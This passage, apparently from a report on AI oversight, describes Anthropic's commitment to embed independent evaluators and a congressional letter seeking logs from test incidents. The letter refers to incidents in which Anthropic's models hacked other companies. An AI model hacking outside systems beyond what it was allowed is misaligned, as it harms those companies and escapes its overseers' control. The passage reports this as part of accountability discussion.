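Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to internal information than outsiders usually get, and it plans to publish a policy proposal on the subject by December 15, 2026. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic had "yet to release the relevant logs" from incidents in which its models hacked other companies. The complaint concerned logs of what the models did during tests, not logs of reads of the weights.
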